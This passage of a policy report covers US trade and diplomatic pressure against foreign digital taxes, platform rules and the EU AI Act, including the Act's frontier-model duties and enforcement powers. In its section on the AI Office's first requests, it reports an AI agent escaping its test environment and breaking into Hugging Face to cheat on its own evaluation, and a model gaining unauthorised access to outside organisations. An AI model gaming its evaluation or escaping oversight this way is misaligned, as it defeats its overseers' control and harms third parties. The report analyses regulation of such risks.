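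The United States has begun to campaign openly against such rules in other countries. In a cable dated 18 February 2026 and signed by Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the State Department told diplomats to oppose "unnecessarily burdensome regulations", including laws that require companies to store data locally. It cited the GDPR as an example of a burdensome rule and said that such laws would limit AI and cloud services, according to a Reuters report in CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026).

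The cable asked diplomats to track new proposals and to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and others set up in 2022. The forum certifies companies that meet shared privacy standards, much as Safe Harbor relied on companies' promises. It does not limit what governments may collect. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former intelligence regulator, told Reuters that the previous administration had tried to woo European customers, while this one was demanding that they disregard their own privacy rules. The Reuters report describes lobbying and talking points but no penalties for governments that refuse.

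## Digital taxes and platform rules in 2025 and 2026

Washington has mostly used diplomats to fight foreign data rules. The Trump administration has used tariffs against governments that tax or fine American internet companies, and it has usually said which rule it wants changed.

The disputes concern digital services taxes and platform rules. A digital services tax is a levy on the revenue large internet companies earn from a country's users. Governments tax revenue rather than profit because these companies can book their profits elsewhere. Platform rules govern how the largest companies treat competitors, customers and illegal content. The EU's two main ones are the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other online harms.

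### Canada drops its tax

Canada's parliament passed a 3 percent digital services tax in June 2024. It covered online marketplaces, advertising, social media and the sale of user data, and applied only to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. The tax applied retroactively from 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered three years. American companies expected to owe about US$2 billion.

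The Biden administration had objected too, and in August 2024 it asked for formal consultations under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. On 27 June 2025, Trump ended all trade talks with Canada and said he would set a new tariff on its goods within a week. He wrote that Canada was "obviously copying the European Union". American officials had similarly worried that other allies would copy New Zealand.

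Canada's government had said earlier that month that the tax would go ahead, but on Sunday night it halted collection and promised a bill to repeal the law. Talks resumed the next day, with 21 July as the target for an agreement. This retreat is easier than most to attribute to Washington, because Washington specifically cited the tax in its threat and Canada reversed course within about two days.

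The sums help explain why. Parliament's budget officer had estimated that the tax would raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sold the United States more than C$500 billion of goods a year, about three-quarters of its goods exports. An average tariff increase of roughly a quarter of a percentage point on those goods would have collected as much as the tax.

In return, Canada got the talks back and avoided the unspecified tariff Trump had threatened, but it did not get an agreement. On 1 August Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent, citing fentanyl. In October he broke off talks again, this time over an Ontario government television advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

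Drezner warned that conceding gives the country applying pressure a reputation it can use in later disputes. In August 2025, two months after Canada's retreat, Trump threatened more tariffs and limits on chip exports against every country that had digital taxes or platform rules.

### Britain keeps its tax

Britain has charged a 2 percent tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces since April 2020, which raises about £800 million a year. The United States targeted this tax long before it targeted Canada's. In 2021 it announced 25 percent tariffs on $887 million of British goods, suspended them at once, and dropped them that November. Britain had agreed to withdraw the tax when a planned global system for taxing large companies took effect, but that system never did.

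In May 2025 Britain became the first country to reach a trade deal with the second Trump administration. It kept its digital services tax, accepted a 10 percent tariff on most goods and got the tariff on its cars reduced. But in December 2025 Washington paused a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly in part because of the tax.

Canada's concession did not get it a lower headline tariff rate than Britain's. EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026) lists both countries at 10 percent under new tariffs that began on 24 July 2026, with some products exempt. On the same day, the British government announced that the United States had removed its tariffs on Scotch whisky, after an agreement reached during King Charles's state visit.

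Britain could also defy the United States more easily than Canada could. Its tax was lower and five years old, and no large back payment was about to come due. By American figures, the United States sells Britain more goods than it buys, so Trump had less of a grievance. Britain also relies much less on American customers.

### How Section 301 works

The US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, runs Section 301 investigations. Each has four main steps:

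1. The office publishes a notice and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. It collects written comments and holds a hearing.
3. It decides, normally within twelve months, whether the practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.
4. If so, it proposes a remedy, takes comments again and imposes it.

The test is broad, since a practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any trade agreement, as long as the office finds it unfair. The remedy can also fall on a different industry, so the United States can answer a rule about search engines with a tariff on cars. It can also charge fees on foreign services or restrict them. In December 2025 the office named European companies that had long had access to the American market, including DHL, SAP and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against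 EU firms over digital tax*.

Until 2026 Trump had a quicker way to impose tariffs, a 1977 emergency law that he read as letting him tax any country's imports at any rate as soon as he declared an emergency. He used it for his largest tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10 percent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. In May the US trade court declared that tariff unlawful too, according to Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2026).

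The Trump administration then turned to Section 301, which has no fixed ceiling on rates and allows tariffs to last four years or longer. In 2025 a federal appeals court had upheld the tariffs Trump imposed on China under it in his first term. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), the Trade Representative said after the Supreme Court's ruling that new Section 301 investigations would address many of the same issues as the lost tariffs. In July the Trade Representative's office found that sixty economies, which together supply 99.4 percent of American imports, had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. It put tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on those economies. The EU has passed a forced-labour ban, but the office objected that it applies only from December 2027 and lacks key elements, according to Daily Sabah's *US floats new tariffs over forced labor claims, irking EU,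 China*.

A law for investigating particular practices has thus produced something close to a worldwide tariff, but the procedure still takes time. In June 2025 Trump could promise Canada a tariff within a week, but an investigation of factory overcapacity in sixteen economies opened on 11 March 2026 and reached findings only on 25 November. By then the office had received more than 1,070 written comments and heard nearly 140 witnesses (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026).

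No outside body now limits the amount of US retaliation, the way WTO arbitrators did in the beef dispute. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled against Trump's first-term tariffs on China, but the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

### The Google fine

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Gatekeepers may not unfairly favour their own services and must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act.

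On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million. Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* attributes slightly more than half of the fine to how Google ranked its own services in search results and the rest to restrictions on developers in its Play app store. Google had 60 days to comply.

The Commission was careful in fining Google. It set the fine at about a quarter of one percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, and it praised Google's proposed search changes as "substantial progress towards compliance". It may also have been careful about timing in September 2025, when it reportedly delayed an earlier Google fine for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns about tariffs.

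The Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), saying that the fine endangered stable trade relations and that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU's fines on American companies. He predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and promised "a substantial TARIFF", according to Superville and Binkley's *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

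Trump's action followed earlier preparation and pressure from some members of Congress. Greer had told Congress in April that some Section 301 actions were already in draft, The Korea Times (2026) reported. In July, 25 members of the House of Representatives had asked for an investigation of the EU's digital rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

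### Where the threat stands in December 2026

The Trade Representative's office does not appear to have formally opened the investigation Trump announced. He wrote that his post should serve as notice, but the law requires the office to open a case and publish its reasons. The Google fine has not led to a tariff.

The office did propose a 15 percent tariff on EU goods on 25 November, but it resulted from the overcapacity investigation, which began four months before the fine and concerns cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. By the standard set out at the start, this tariff is not a cost of the Digital Markets Act.

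The proposed tariff would add at most five percentage points to the total duty on most EU goods. The July tariff brings that total, including the normal duty, up to 10 percent, and the new one would bring it up to 15 percent, the ceiling the EU accepted in its 2025 trade deal. Greer has argued that the deal lets the United States impose tariffs "up to a certain level", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. will uphold tariff caps in deals with EU, Japan, and others*. The Commission rejected the overcapacity complaint and told Washington to respect the ceiling, as HuffPost Greece's *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (2026) reported. Comments close on 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January.

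Washington has tied a tariff to the EU's digital rules most clearly in the case of steel. It charges 50 percent on European steel and aluminium for reasons unrelated to the internet, but in November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the US would lower the duties only if the EU softened its digital rules (Corlin, 2025, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*). Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice president in charge of competition, answered that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, 2025, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*).

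Neither side had moved much a year later. In October 2026 the administration repeated the condition, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner in Brussels. This suggests that enforcement had not softened enough to satisfy it. The duties were still as high as 50 percent on 1 December, when Euronews published *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026), on whether the EU would retaliate. Without the Digital Markets Act, the EU might have had steel relief for the past year or more, though Washington could have found another reason to refuse it.

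The EU has been slower to retaliate than to issue fines. It prepared tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but suspended them after the 2025 deal. On 31 July 2026, a week after Trump's announcement, the Commission extended the suspension, according to EY.

The EU has also dropped some rules before adopting them. In the 2025 trade deal, it promised not to make internet companies pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate, although European operators had wanted such payments for years. That spring the Commission had also considered an EU-wide digital levy to help fund the next long-term budget, but it left the levy out of the proposal it published on 16 July, eleven days before the deal. The timing suggests that the trade talks influenced this decision, though the Commission did not say so.

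Member states face similar pressure. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on EU countries planning new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). Greer had already cited France's decision not to raise its tax to 6 percent as a success. France's economy minister had warned lawmakers against a steep increase because he expected retaliation.

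### The fine against one percentage point of tariff

The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. If that trade stayed the same, raising tariffs by one percentage point would bring in €5.3 billion a year, about six times the Google fine.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Google fine | €0.89 billion, once |
| One extra point on all €530 billion | €5.3 billion a year |
| One extra point if exemptions and lost sales removed half the trade | €2.65 billion a year |
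| Tariff increase that would raise as much as the fine in one year | 0.17 of a point |

By this measure, the United States could answer the fine many times over with a tariff increase that most shoppers would not notice.

But different parties pay the two sums. Google pays the fine into the EU budget, where it reduces what member states have to contribute. American importers pay the tariff to the US Treasury, and economists studying the 2018 and 2019 tariffs found that American buyers bore nearly all the cost through higher prices. If European exporters absorbed a tenth of a one-point tariff by cutting their prices, they would lose about €0.5 billion a year, less than the fine. They would also lose some sales, which are harder to estimate.

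The tariff threat has political force because it would hurt industries with no stake in the dispute. A Bavarian carmaker gains nothing from how Google ranks hotels, and it will ask its government why it should suffer for a decision about search results. The United States used the same method on a much smaller scale with its tariffs on Roquefort. But tariffs would also hurt American buyers, who vote, so Washington has its own reason not to carry out the threat. This makes the threat less lopsided than it looks from the headline figures.

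### Do the rules discriminate?

The American complaint is that Europe wrote these rules to target American companies. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest version. Six of the first seven gatekeepers were American: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Booking Holdings, which owns the Dutch travel site Booking.com. The seventh was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A company qualifies as a gatekeeper partly by having at least €7.5 billion in annual European revenue or a market value of €75 billion, which few European internet companies can reach. During the drafting, Parliament's lead negotiator said the law should concentrate on the five largest American companies.

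Greer also objects to what the rules require, saying that orders on Google's Android system and search services amount to "de facto forced technology transfer" and endanger users' privacy and security. Google says complying has forced it to remove search features Europeans like and weaken protections in its app store.

European officials reply that the law applies to any sufficiently large company, whatever its nationality. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the bloc's regulations were "democratically adopted", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025). He was willing to discuss them, but told Euronews (2026) in April, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation."

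Šefčovič's point about democracy doesn't answer the charge of discrimination, since an elected parliament can still discriminate. A better reply is that, as Axios notes, a US judge also found that Google had illegally monopolised online advertising technology, the market behind the EU's $3.5 billion fine of September 2025. A law aimed at companies with great market power will mostly affect American ones as long as most such companies are American. The drafters knew this, and some wanted it, but that does not make the conduct they restricted harmless.

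Even with a neutral threshold, a frontier AI rule would face a stronger version of the same charge of targeting American companies, because almost every Western developer large enough to fall under it is American.

### Visa bans

In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading users with its paid verification badges and for not being transparent about advertising and data. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said such people had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms" to punish views they opposed.

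The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner and the main political force behind the Digital Services Act. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and within days a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

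None of the five could have lifted the fine on X. Breton had left the Commission in September 2024, and the other four were private citizens. The bans therefore punished past conduct and warned others. They cost American companies nothing, which made them easier to impose than a tariff, and they targeted individuals whom the EU could not easily compensate. French President Emmanuel Macron called the bans intimidation, and the Commission condemned them.

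American officials described the bans as a defence of free speech, arguing that platforms apply European content rules to Americans too. Europeans answered that the Act covers services offered in the EU and leaves each country's law to define what is illegal. The American concern has some basis, because companies sometimes apply one content policy worldwide. But the department treated the actions of both Breton and a campaigner who reports hateful posts as coercion, although they did quite different things.

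The bans have not changed the Act. Their effect on serving officials is much harder to detect, because a regulator who expects to need an American visa has no reason to say that this need influenced a decision.

### South Korea's promise and Australia's age limit

South Korea had been debating rules for large online platforms for years. In November 2025, before it had passed a platform law, it promised as part of its trade deal not to use digital laws to discriminate against American companies. Greer pressed South Korea to keep that promise. In testimony reproduced in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), he said that his office was "holding their feet to the fire" and could use Section 301 if necessary.

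Australia has kept its social media age limit, which took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires the largest services, most of them American, to keep out children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Greer named Australia among the countries where he wanted results, but Washington has not tied a tariff to the age limit.

| Country | Rule | What the government did | Tariff from 24 July 2026 |
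|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% digital services tax | Withdrew it in two days | 10% |
| Britain | 2% digital services tax | Kept it | 10% |
| EU | Digital Markets Act | Kept enforcing it | 10%, including the normal duty |
| South Korea | Proposed platform law | Promised not to discriminate | 12.5%, including the normal duty |
| Australia | Social media age limit | Kept it | 12.5% |

The official reason for these rates is forced labour, so they do not measure how strongly Washington objects to each digital rule. They also exclude separate duties on cars and steel. Even so, governments that gave way on digital rules did not get a lower general rate than those that refused.

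Brazil has fared worse than any of them. In June 2026 the Trade Representative's office proposed a 25 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods after an investigation that covered digital trade alongside ethanol, deforestation and other complaints. By November the office was inviting comments on changes to its action against Brazil (USTR 2026). Because the case covered so many complaints, nobody can say how much of the tariff is due to Brazil's digital rules.

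## The EU's rules for frontier AI models

The EU's AI Act places binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Most of these developers are American companies. No other American ally legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The Act became law in August 2024. The Trump administration began objecting in early 2025, but the duties on general-purpose models, including the frontier rules, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

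### The threshold and the duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale, have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
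- They must assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- They must protect the model and the computers that run it from attack and theft.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model. The developer may then argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk if it considers the model dangerous. Computing power is an imperfect sign of danger, because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same amount, but a developer can estimate it before training ends.

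The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. It also does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it avoids the problem of joint military operations that complicated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties.

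### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. The AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out that this left developers unsure whether they were complying and regulators unsure how to judge them. Thirteen independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

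A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test each model against those limits and send the AI Office a report on the results. It must usually bring in outside evaluators. The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Position | Companies | What follows |
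|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | They can show that they obey the Act by following the Code |
| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | It must show in other ways that it obeys the transparency and copyright rules |
| Signed nothing | Meta and the Chinese developers | They have the same legal duties and can expect more questions |

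Most of the American companies affected by the Code's safety duties agreed to them, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which weakens any American claim that the duties are unworkable. Even xAI accepted the part about severe risks, although TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get.

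### What the Commission can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's powers escalate in stages. The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

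The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company at more than €9 billion, about ten times the fine the Commission gave Google in July 2026. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

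Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation from July 2026, the Commission may ask for source code and weights when evaluating a model. Weights are the numbers produced by training that make the model work. The Commission may also ask for at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and may make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' work so that the company cannot study the tests. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before formally opening a case if there is initial evidence of a breach. The regulation has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

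The EU can demand access to an American company's model weights, its most valuable trade secret, whereas New Zealand never required the US Navy to disclose anything about its ships. Washington could object that giving more people access to the weights makes them easier to steal. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring outside experts to keep what they see confidential and to follow security rules.

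The European Commission plans to use these formal powers only when informal discussions with developers fail. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) describes informal technical discussions as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that in this respect "nothing changes" in August.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. He found the requests more complicated than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

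Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than thirty companies got separate questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

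The requests followed two serious incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was trying to cheat on its own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the Act. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

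In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The European Commission also called a special meeting of its sixty-member scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told Constantin that this puts the tests beyond the Commission's reach. But the duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks that arise from a model's development, which gives the Commission a reasonable answer. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale. Reading the exemption broadly would leave a large gap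 in the rules, because developers usually discover what their most capable models can do by testing them before release.

The Commission does not appear to have gone further than requesting information by early December. It has few staff to do more. The unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

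Virkkunen's refusal to name companies may have helped postpone a dispute like the one that began when Denmark applied its ban to particular ships. A public finding against OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test of how much Washington will tolerate.

### What Washington objected to

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that some governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. "America cannot and will not accept that," he said, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

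That April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code of Practice in its existing form. The letter called the Code too burdensome and also criticised the AI Act as a whole, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli's *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Commission said it would not back down.

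The Code appeared ten weeks after the experts' deadline of 2 May. An official told Euronews that the Commission had received requests to keep the consultation open longer. The American letter may have contributed to the delay, but the Code still came out before the duties it explains took effect.

The experts softened the text while drafting it. Their March 2025 draft moved some risks, such as large-scale discrimination, from the list that developers had to assess to an optional one. Fortune (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had helped write the Act feared the Commission was weakening the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. Vance had spoken a month before the draft, so American pressure could have contributed. But the US letter came after the draft, and the companies had been lobbying for months.

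The final Code kept the provisions closest to frontier safety. It requires signatories to assess the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also kept the requirement for outside testing, with exceptions, although a Google executive had said in February that such testing went too far.

In their August 2025 joint statement on trade, the EU and the US promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act. The Trump administration later offered to cut steel tariffs if the EU softened its digital rules, a vaguer demand that could cover the Act. The US does not appear to have tied a specific tariff to the Act's duties for frontier models.

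### Did American pressure cause the delay?

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act. The resulting Regulation 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. This category is based on how people use AI, not on how capable a model is.

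| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems used on their own, as in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay seems unlikely to have been a concession to Washington. The administration's best-documented complaint was about the Code, but the EU postponed other rules and left in place the duties that fall most directly on American AI companies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU also widened the AI Office's authority over systems that a company builds on its own models and over AI in the largest online platforms.

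The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards, which were supposed to tell companies how to comply, and to member states' slowness in setting up supervising authorities. Recitals give only the legislators' stated reasons, but Virkkunen's earlier remarks support this explanation. Before the proposal, she said she opposed delaying the Act but stressed that standards had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

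European companies had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. That September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had influenced the Commission, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. He was more positive about the rules already in force and said the codes signed by most major developers had clarified their responsibilities. The EU delayed the high-risk rules, as Draghi had wanted, but not the duties on general-purpose models. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime, a change that matters more to European manufacturers than to American AI companies.

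American pressure may still have made the delay easier to accept. American companies also sell high-risk systems, and they gained the same extra time. In 2025 the Commission was trying to protect a fragile trade deal, so it had less reason to resist a delay that Washington would welcome. But there is no known paper trail like the one behind the deleted GDPR article, and the evidence does not show that American pressure caused the delay. Missing standards and European complaints together are enough to explain it.

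The Omnibus made one small change to the frontier rules by removing the Commission's power to give the Code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. The legislators called that step unnecessary because the Code has limited legal effect. The change does not reduce anyone's duties, but the Commission loses one way to give the Code more force against companies that refuse to sign.

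### Do EU safety terms travel?

The Act applies only to models offered in the EU, so its effect elsewhere depends on whether developers treat European customers differently. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument they credit to Christoph, that AI developers can easily do so. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, which left them little reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum. This adds little cost because the developer has already paid for the expensive part, the model. However, the EU may eventually require safety measures that change a frontier model itself, and under this argument it could then influence developers everywhere if it set those requirements early enough.

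The opposing argument, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to Iradukunda (2025), starts from that exception. The Code's safety measures apply to the model, not the products built on it. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code follow it worldwide.

Both arguments are partly right, because the Act's duties differ in how easily a developer can confine them to Europe.

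| What the developer does | Who benefits outside the EU | Can the developer limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model for dangerous abilities | Everyone who uses the same model | Hardly |
| Trains the model to refuse dangerous requests | Everyone who uses the same model | Only by training another version |
| Adds a filter that blocks some requests or answers | Only users whose requests pass through the filter | Yes, by region |
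| Secures the weights against theft | Everyone, since a thief could use the model anywhere | Hardly |
| Files reports and documents with the AI Office | Few people, unless the documents become public | Yes |

Developers rely on filters for some of their strongest protections against misuse, and a company could switch them on for Europe alone. It would have little commercial reason to limit filters against biological weapons to Europe, since an attack using its model would damage the company wherever the attacker lived. It would have more reason to offer Europeans a different product where safeguards annoy paying customers.

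It is hard to tell whether the Code has changed what companies do. In July 2026 OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). OpenAI may have adopted European terms, or the experts may have written into the Code what the leading companies already did. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks in 2023, well before work on the Code began. Even if the Code only recorded existing practices, it has some effect, because a company that later abandons one of them in Europe may now be breaking the law.

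A developer's third choice is to keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its dispute was mainly about privacy law. If other companies did the same, the EU's terms would not spread, and Europeans would go without those models.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the commentator Anton Leicht thinks that the Act has faltered through repeated delays, that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI. The Omnibus supports his point about delays only for the high-risk rules. The requests of August 2026 show that the Commission is willing to ask the leading companies difficult questions, but it has not yet taken a decision that would cost one of them much money.

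### What a withdrawal order would cost Europe

The EU's threat of fines depends on companies preferring to comply rather than leave. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would give up about 1.7 percent of its annual worldwide revenue for each month it stayed out, so within two months it would lose more than the maximum fine. A large company would therefore usually do better to pay and comply. Leaving becomes more attractive if a developer earns little in the EU or expects the same demands year after year.

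A withdrawal order would also hurt Europeans. Businesses, hospitals and public offices that had built services on the model would have to move them to another one, retest them and perhaps rewrite them. Small companies whose only product relied on it might not survive. The EU would lose a tool for finding weaknesses in its own software, while attackers elsewhere could still use the model. Before the enforcement powers took effect, the EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and got it only in June 2026, according to The Next Web.

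The disruption from withdrawing a model depends most on whether a similar one remains available. If the Commission withdrew one company's model and competitors offered something nearly as good, most customers could switch within weeks or months. If it found the same failing in all the leading American models, it could not enforce the rule against all of them without setting back much of the European economy. The Commission is therefore more likely to use the power against a single developer that is clearly worse than the others. Blocking a new release would be even less disruptive, since customers could keep using the previous version.

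A withdrawal order would also give Europeans only partial protection, because someone outside the EU could still use the model to attack a European power grid. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so an order to stop selling it in Europe would not have prevented the attack. If a developer had already released a model's weights publicly, the Commission could stop official distribution but could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

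The power to withdraw a model is most useful as a threat, and the Commission can get much of what it wants without carrying it out. It could get a developer to promise to add a safeguard, delay a release or let outside experts test a model, and then make that promise binding. But the Commission also negotiates trade with Washington, so before withdrawing an American model it would have to consider how the United States might retaliate against European exports.

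## Britain and South Korea: frontier AI rules weighed against the alliance

In Britain and South Korea, unlike in the EU, the government that would regulate American AI companies also manages the alliance with Washington. Both governments have a lot to lose in a quarrel with Washington. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops and borders a nuclear-armed enemy, and Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. South Korea has nonetheless passed a frontier AI law, though with very small penalties. Britain promised one in 2024 but has still not introduced a bill.

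### What twenty governments have made binding

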